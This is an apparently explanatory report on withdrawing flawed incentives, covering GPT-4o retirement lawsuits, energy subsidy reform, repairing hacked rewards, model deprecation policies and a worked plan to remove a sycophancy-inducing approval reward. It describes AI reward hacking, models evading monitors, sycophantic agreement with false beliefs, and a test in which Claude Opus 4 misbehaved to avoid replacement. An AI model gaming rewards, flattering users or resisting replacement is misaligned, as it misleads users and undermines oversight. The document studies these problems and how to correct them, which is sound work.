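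More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 the campaigning law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. It expects them to join a group of cases in San Francisco challenging the design and release of GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

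These are allegations from people with a strong interest in proving them. Even if a court accepts that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, that would not show how often GPT-4o caused such harm or how much less often another model would have. Someone might also have talked to GPT-4o because they were already in crisis.

Not every complaint about ChatGPT can be counted as a harm of keeping GPT-4o. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. If that happened, ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, and avoiding unsafe advice was one of the areas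 where the newer models did worse than GPT-4o in Keeman and Keeman's test.

GPT-4o was worse at recognising a crisis in the scripted conversations, which gives some independent support to the concern about it. Wu reports that OpenAI had also said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. But neither the simulated conversations nor OpenAI's statement measures how many people came to harm.

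The alleged harms of keeping GPT-4o are potentially much more serious than most of the losses that protesters described, since one preventable death could outweigh a great deal of disappointment. However, some people said the model had helped them through anxiety or depression, and losing that support might also have put them at risk. Posts and lawsuits are not enough to determine which risk was larger, because the posts came from people who wanted the model back and the lawsuits from people who believed that ChatGPT had harmed them.

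### Protest and measured harm

A protest shows that people object to a change, and some of them may be suffering badly. To measure the harm, researchers would need to follow people who lost the model and a comparable group who kept it, and record outcomes such as loneliness, mental health or lost income. The studies of #keep4o and Replika posts did not do this.

The closest thing to such a test is a randomised trial of giving up AI assistants altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users in May and June 2026 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Software blocked 36 AI services for two weeks for some participants and for one day for the others.

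People in the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the others. They also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of a chatbot. Their general emotional state did not measurably change, nor did the time they spent working. Among people who answered a further survey two weeks after the ban ended, those from the two-week group were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

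This is better evidence than a collection of posts because the people who lost access were chosen at random. It suggests that withdrawing a technology from people who use it every day can benefit them, even if some miss it. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group about their social lives, 42 per cent of the answers described an improvement and 9 per cent described worse or mixed results. Most of the others reported little change.

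But the trial probably included few people like the most distressed #keep4o protesters. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who thought of GPT-4o as a companion might have refused. Participants also knew they would get AI back. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent), so the two groups were less comparable by the end.

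The trial also removed every major chatbot, whereas OpenAI replaced one model with another. Someone who lost GPT-4o could turn to GPT-5 rather than to a friend, so retiring the model may not have brought the social benefits that Zhao and colleagues found.

The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users twice and found that heavier use was associated with less in-person contact, which was associated with lower well-being. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded 108 people who had stopped using the chatbot by the second survey. The study was observational, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the other way round. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. If both effects are real, taking a companion away could deprive someone of comfort at first but leave them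 less isolated a year later. None of these studies followed people long enough after a withdrawal to find out.

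## How to plan the withdrawal of a flawed incentive

Much of the published advice on ending a flawed incentive comes from hundreds of attempts by governments to cut energy subsidies. Governments subsidise fuel to help people with living costs, but they pay the subsidy on every litre, including those that smugglers take abroad. In 2013 the IMF listed six elements of reform: a comprehensive plan, a communications campaign, phased price increases, more efficient state-owned companies, protection for the poor, and prices that politicians don't set. Much of this also applies to other incentives, but the order of the steps matters and each step has exceptions.

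### 1. Stop new adaptation

Whoever runs a scheme should close it to newcomers before changing the terms for existing participants. Otherwise, announcing the change may attract more people, as it did with Northern Ireland's boiler subsidy, and the later cut will hurt more of them.

OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt its models to their own work. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. In July it stopped new fine-tuning jobs for existing customers that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 2027, eight months after the service closed to newcomers, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

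For a model in training, the developer should remove the faulty reward from every current run and keep the model's answers out of the next model's training data, since the references to goblins in OpenAI's models could spread that way.

Closing a scheme to newcomers first is a mistake if the useful work depends on them. A vaccination payment that excludes new clinics could leave a growing town short of vaccinations. A long closure can also protect existing participants from competition.

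### 2. List what the incentive supports

The list should cover the useful work the incentive produces, the gaming it encourages, and whatever people have bought, borrowed or learned because of it. It should include people who depend on the incentive without receiving it, such as shopkeepers in New Zealand's farming towns. For each item, the planner should ask what will happen the day after the payment stops. In the cobra story, a planner who asked this would have had to consider what breeders would do with their caged snakes.

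A withdrawal plan also needs to address political support. Inchauste and Victor (2017), in *The Political Economy of Energy Subsidy Reform*, report that in the most successful reforms, leaders identified the groups sustaining a subsidy and tried to redirect them or weaken their opposition.

Participants know best how they have adapted to the incentive, but they have a reason to exaggerate what they would lose without it. If a short interruption is safe, pausing the payment for a few randomly chosen participants gives better evidence than asking them.

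Experts disagree about how openly to plan the withdrawal. The IMF recommends consulting the people affected. Robert Behn, an American scholar of public management, warned reformers in 1978 not to announce tentative plans to test public reaction, because the beneficiaries will organise before anyone else takes an interest. His advice makes most sense when a small group could block the change or rush to profit from it, and less sense for fuel prices, which affect almost everyone.

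If the incentive is doing serious harm every day, the planner should look only for things that would become dangerous if people abandoned them, rather than wait for a complete list.

### 3. Choose whether to leave, repair, replace or end it

Repairing an incentive means changing its measure so that gaming it no longer earns the reward but honest work still does. Replacing it means rewarding the useful work in another way. Ending it without a replacement makes sense if the useful work will continue anyway or isn't worth rewarding.

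The table compares the four options for an invented scheme, with all amounts in millions.

| Option | One-off cost | Yearly harm from gaming | Yearly benefit | Net result over two years | Net result over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 6 | −8 | −20 |
| Repair it | 3 | 4 | 6 | +1 | +7 |
| Replace it | 9 | 1 | 5 | −1 | +11 |
| End it | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Repair is the best choice over two years, and replacement is the best over five. The two are equally good over three years, so the choice depends on how long the replacement is likely to last. Leaving the scheme alone would be best if the gaming did less harm than the cheapest correction would cost, which may be true of many small flaws.

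Repairing the incentive becomes less attractive if every correction leads to another exploit, as in Liu, Mou and colleagues' simulated rule systems. If one option carries a small chance of catastrophe, the planner should rule it out before comparing the average outcomes of the others.

### 4. Put the replacement in place first

India ordered factories to burn HFC-23 almost three years after its credits for the gas ended, and factories released the gas in the meantime. Starting a replacement before the old payment stops avoids such a gap.

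When a government withdraws a fuel subsidy, the IMF recommends cash or near-cash payments to the poor, or expanding an existing programme if the government can't arrange such payments. Suppose a household buys 20 litres of fuel a month and the price rises by 50 cents a litre. A payment of $10 a month lets the household buy as much fuel as before. But the household saves an extra 50 cents on each litre it doesn't buy, so the payment protects it without restoring the incentive to burn fuel.

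Running both schemes at once costs more. *Reforming Energy Subsidies in the Arab Region* (Lee, Nashin and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to put the savings from reform into social and development spending, but governments get those savings only after the subsidy falls. Behn told reformers to accept higher costs in the short term.

The replacement should not start before the old incentive ends if people can collect both payments for the same work, or if nobody has tested the replacement for exploits. In AI training, an old reward that is still large can also outweigh a new one. In that case, the developer should test the new reward on a separate copy of the model and then switch all at once.

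### 5. Set the pace, notice and compensation

Phasing out an incentive reduces harm only if large steps do disproportionately more damage than small ones, as the earlier calculation of pace showed. Fuel prices may meet that condition. *The Determinants of Successful Energy Subsidy Reforms* (Agnolucci, Gasim and Yaseen) analysed 392 reforms in 44 countries between 1995 and 2022 and found that larger price increases were more likely to lead to unrest or reversal. *Lessons from an International Review* (Gasim, Agnolucci and Ekins, 2026) examined 417 attempts and found that petrol price rises above 50 per cent seemed to double the frequency of failure.

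These results are weaker evidence for withdrawing an incentive slowly than they appear. Governments may impose the largest increases during economic crises, when unrest is already more likely. Agnolucci and colleagues also count a reform as successful if it lasts and causes no unrest, so a reform they call successful may not have left people better off.

Withdrawing an incentive in small steps can fail if gaming it is still worthwhile after each step. For example, if petrol sells for a tenth of its price across the border, doubling the domestic price still leaves smugglers a large profit.

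Four circumstances favour ending an incentive at once:

- It does severe harm every day.
- Few people have had time to adapt to it.
- Notice would cause a rush that nobody can prevent.
- A partial cut would leave the exploit profitable.

Otherwise, people need enough notice to finish what they have started and find an alternative. *When Do Subsidy Reforms Stick*, which compares reforms in Iran, Nigeria and India, suggests that public support depends partly on a clearly communicated plan. Compensation can help people who adapted honestly, but it should pay for their losses rather than let them continue a harmful activity. The American tobacco buyout compensated quota owners for their losses in this way. Compensation is a mistake if it goes to people who gamed the scheme or encourages others to lobby for the next one.

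### 6. Keep measuring after the payment stops

When a payment ends, participants often lose their reason for keeping records, as many British doctors did. The organisation should therefore pay for measurement separately and start measuring before the withdrawal, so that it can compare later results with the earlier trend. It should use at least one measure that participants don't control, such as air samples or laboratory results. If it withdraws the payment in stages, choosing at random who loses it first provides a comparison group.

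Measuring everyone is wasteful if it costs more than the harm it might reveal. A random sample is usually enough, unless the harm is rare and serious.

### 7. Decide in advance what would halt or reverse it

Without a rule, the decision to continue the withdrawal may depend on who protests loudest, or on whether officials are willing to admit a mistake. Bolivia removed its fuel subsidies in 2010 and then restored them after a public outcry, according to the World Economic Forum (2014). Gasim and colleagues found that a failed first attempt makes later reform harder. They also suggest partial reversals, which let a government respond to protests while keeping some of the reform's benefit.

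The rule has to allow for transition harm. In the invented town with the cobra bounty, a rule that restored the bounty as soon as snakebites rose would have ended a worthwhile reform in its first year without recapturing the snakes.

Restoring the incentive is the wrong response if it can't repair the damage already done. A promise to restore it can also do harm by encouraging people to keep their old equipment and wait. Any rule for when to restore it should depend on a result that opponents of the withdrawal can't easily produce themselves.

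### Correcting a model in training

A developer who finds a flawed reward has four main ways to correct the model, and can combine them.

| Method | Suits a case where | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint | A clean copy exists and the developer can afford to repeat the later training | The new run may learn another exploit |
| Continue with a corrected reward | Honest answers now score higher than the exploit | The habit can persist if both score the same |
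| Add a penalty | The developer can detect nearly every form of the exploit, and the model sometimes works honestly | The model may shift to exploits that the monitor misses |
| Filter the training data | Bad examples taught the habit and the developer can recognise them | Filtering doesn't change a model that has already learned from them |

Filtering is worth combining with any of the other options because it protects the next model. Khalifa and colleagues found that it worked better than a penalty, but their models had barely begun to cheat. Once a model has learned an exploit thoroughly, the choice is mainly between restarting and continuing.

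To decide whether to continue training the current model, the developer can collect several answers to each of a few hundred questions and score them under the corrected reward. If honest answers are common and score higher than exploitative ones, continued training should work. If almost every answer contains the exploit, the developer first needs to give the model examples of honest work or return to an earlier checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint before every change to a reward makes that return possible.

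### Repairing a reward from people's choices

The developer also has to decide what the corrected reward should be. A method from October 2025, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps the original reward and learns a correction, g, from people's choices:

repaired reward = original reward + g.

The method first trains a policy on the current reward. It then shows people pairs of attempts, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, which may be an older or simpler way of doing the task. People choose the better attempt in each pair, the method adjusts g to fit their choices, and the cycle repeats.

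One test used a simulated robot that waters tomatoes. If the robot stands at a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and the flawed reward is based on how they look. Suppose standing there earns a reward of 100, the reference policy earns 50 for actually watering half the plants, and people prefer the reference policy. The correction could raise the reward for watering half the plants above 100, but that might teach the robot that watering half is ideal. The method instead favours cutting the reward for standing at the sprinkler to below 50. It is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with people's choices.

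The researchers also tested the method on motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin doses. By the end of each test, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a new reward from scratch. But these were all simulations, each run three times, and none involved a language model. A program made the choices using the true reward.

The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee has demanding conditions:

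- People make no mistakes, and judge each attempt by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available.
- They compare every pair of attempts that the two policies could produce.
- The repaired reward agrees with all their choices.
- Training finds the best possible policy for that reward.

Even the experiments did not meet the first condition, because their simulated choices contained mistakes. The proof doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. It also guarantees little if the reference policy is poor, although the repaired policies did better than the reference in every test.

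A second proof shows that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, so the limit on the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that the value of an attempt is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows. It applies to a version of the method that explores more widely than the one used in the experiments.

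### Testing the corrected model

The developer should keep a record of the old training's instructions, answer formats, software tools and typical subjects, because some misbehaviour may appear only when a prompt resembles that training. To catch it, the developer should ask each test question in ordinary form, then with each of these cues separately, and then with the cues together. The developer should also put the same questions to a model that was never trained with the flawed reward, to measure how much misbehaviour the cues produce by themselves.

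A developer needs a large test to detect rare failures. Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models had a failure rate of 0.41 per cent. At that rate, a test of 100 independent answers has about a 66 per cent chance of finding no failures (0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66). The developer would need about 730 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

If the model fails, the developer can add prompts with the old cues to the corrective training. The developer should leave some cues out of that training to test later whether the correction also works on cues the model wasn't trained on.

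The developer should next test whether the correction survives further fine-tuning. This means fine-tuning one copy of the corrected model on the kind of data it will be trained on next and another on a few hundred examples of the old exploit, then repeating every test on both. For comparison, the developer should give the same corrective training and fine-tuning to a model that never learned the exploit. If the corrected model takes up the exploit faster than the comparison model, the old training has left a weakness that the first round of tests missed.

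These tests are excessive for a harmless verbal habit but worth running on a model that writes security software or gives medical advice.

### Retiring a deployed model

AI companies regularly retire old models, whether or not those models had flawed rewards. Customers have often built software around a particular model, so the companies' rules for retiring models show how to withdraw something that people have adapted to. The table gives the rules for developers who build on the models. Google's rules date from May 2026.

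| Company | Minimum notice | Access after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Some developers can pay for dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Usually none |
| Google Cloud | No fixed period, but Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | None |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three for the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that it will shut down for developers in January 2027. It didn't explain the difference in its notice.

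Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring its Claude models. In late 2024, according to an earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations*, it gave at least six months for most models and closed them to new customers once it had scheduled their retirement. By October 2025 it promised only 60 days. According to the current edition, Claude Opus 4.5 will get exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027, whereas Claude Opus 3 had just over six months.

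Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing an earliest retirement date for each current model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will remain available until at least 9 November 2027. Customers can consider that date before they build on a model, whereas a retirement notice reaches them afterwards.

According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, Google blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it, while existing customers can keep using it. This stops new customers from adapting to a model that will soon be withdrawn. However, a customer who joined the day before the block would have only about a month to recover the cost of moving to the model.

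Advance notice is most useful if the old and new models are available at the same time. OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to both and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Most ChatGPT users could not make this comparison when they first lost access to GPT-4o.

Fixed versions also help. Google offers some model names that always point to its latest stable version and others that point to one unchanging version. A customer using the first kind may find that carefully written prompts suddenly stop working. The second kind prevents this, but requests fail once Google retires the version. Fixed versions suit customers who will test a replacement before then, while a small project that nobody maintains may be safer with automatic updates.

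A company can also keep a retired model's weights, which makes the withdrawal reversible. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, but did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included the loss to users and researchers when a model is retired and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited tests using fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 misbehaved to avoid replacement when it had no other way to object.

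Keeping a retired model's weights doesn't by itself help someone who has lost a favourite model. Anthropic says it can't keep every model running because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers kept access and developers could apply for it. Anthropic did not promise the same for later models.

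Preserving a model's weights is wrong if the model is dangerous enough. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* gives the example of a model that can help build biological weapons. A criminal might steal its weights, or the model might copy them elsewhere. Such a case would justify breaking the promise to preserve them.

Others think Anthropic's measures fall short. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are averse to being retired, and that ignoring this may damage the alignment of later models. A model's statements about retirement are weak evidence that retirement harms it, because they may reflect its training text or how someone asked. But later models can learn from published accounts of how companies treated earlier ones, so the effect on their behaviour is worth testing.

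### A worked plan for removing an approval reward

A hypothetical company runs an assistant that handles a million conversations a day. Six months ago, the company added a reward for answers that users were likely to approve of. In about 20,000 conversations a day, the user holds a false belief that matters, such as a mistake about tax. The assistant now agrees with 24 per cent of these beliefs, or about 4,800 a day. The last checkpoint before the reward was added agreed with 8 per cent.

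The company first removes the approval reward from all its training and stops saving the assistant's answers as examples. It then lists what the reward supported. Reviewers find 82 per cent of the current model's answers clear, compared with 70 per cent for the old checkpoint, so some of what the reward taught was useful. A survey also shows that some people rely on the assistant for encouragement.

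The company decides to replace the reward. Reviewers will score clarity without seeing whether the user approved. New training questions will include equal numbers of users who are right and users who are wrong, and the company will penalize the model for agreeing with a false belief. The company tests this on separate copies of the model, with the following invented results.

| Version | Agrees with false beliefs | The same, with cues from the approval training | The same, after further fine-tuning | Clear answers |
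|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 24% | 36% | 25% | 82% |
| Current model, approval reward removed | 22% | 34% | 23% | 81% |
| Current model, new rewards | 7% | 13% | 9% | 81% |
| Old checkpoint, new rewards | 6% | 7% | 7% | 80% |

Removing the reward alone achieves little. Restarting from the old checkpoint gives the best result, but it takes six weeks to reach all users, compared with two weeks for correcting the current model. Over 26 weeks, the number of false beliefs that the assistant would endorse is:

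- 873,600 if the company does nothing (182 days × 4,800)
- 302,400 if it corrects the current model (14 × 4,800 + 168 × 1,400)
- 369,600 if it restarts (42 × 4,800 + 140 × 1,200)

The company corrects the current model and trains the restarted one in the background for its next scheduled release. If the false beliefs had concerned drug doses, the company should have rolled back to the old checkpoint on the first day. That would have prevented 44,800 endorsements during the two weeks of waiting, but answers would have been less clear and users would have gone through an extra change.

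Business customers, who account for a tenth of the conversations, get 60 days to test their software against the corrected version. The extra 46 days on the old model lead to about 15,600 more endorsements. The company accepts this for tax questions, but it wouldn't for medical ones. New business customers can use only the corrected version. Other users get a week's warning, along with an optional encouraging style that the company has tested for agreement with false beliefs.

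Before releasing the corrected version to everyone, the company gives it to a randomly chosen tenth of individual users for a week and compares them with another tenth who keep the old version. It expects the share of approving ratings to fall from 80 to about 75 per cent. That fall isn't a reason to stop, because the old version got some of those ratings by agreeing with users' mistakes.

The company writes down that it will halt the trial if the new version agrees with more than 12 per cent of false beliefs, or if the share of users who have to ask the same question again rises by more than 2 percentage points from its current 12 per cent. With 20,000 conversations in each group, the margin of error on the change in repeat questions is about 0.6 points, so a 2-point rise would be clear. With only 500 in each group, the margin would be 4 points, too large for the rule to be useful. The company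 will also return the trial group to the old version if the new one handles emergencies worse.

Suppose that in the trial the corrected model agrees with 8 per cent of false beliefs, 12.5 per cent of users ask again, and emergency responses are no worse. Approving ratings fall to 73 per cent, and some users complain that the assistant has become disagreeable. The company follows its own rules and releases the model. It keeps checking a random sample of conversations every week, including some that resemble the old approval training, where the corrected model was weakest.
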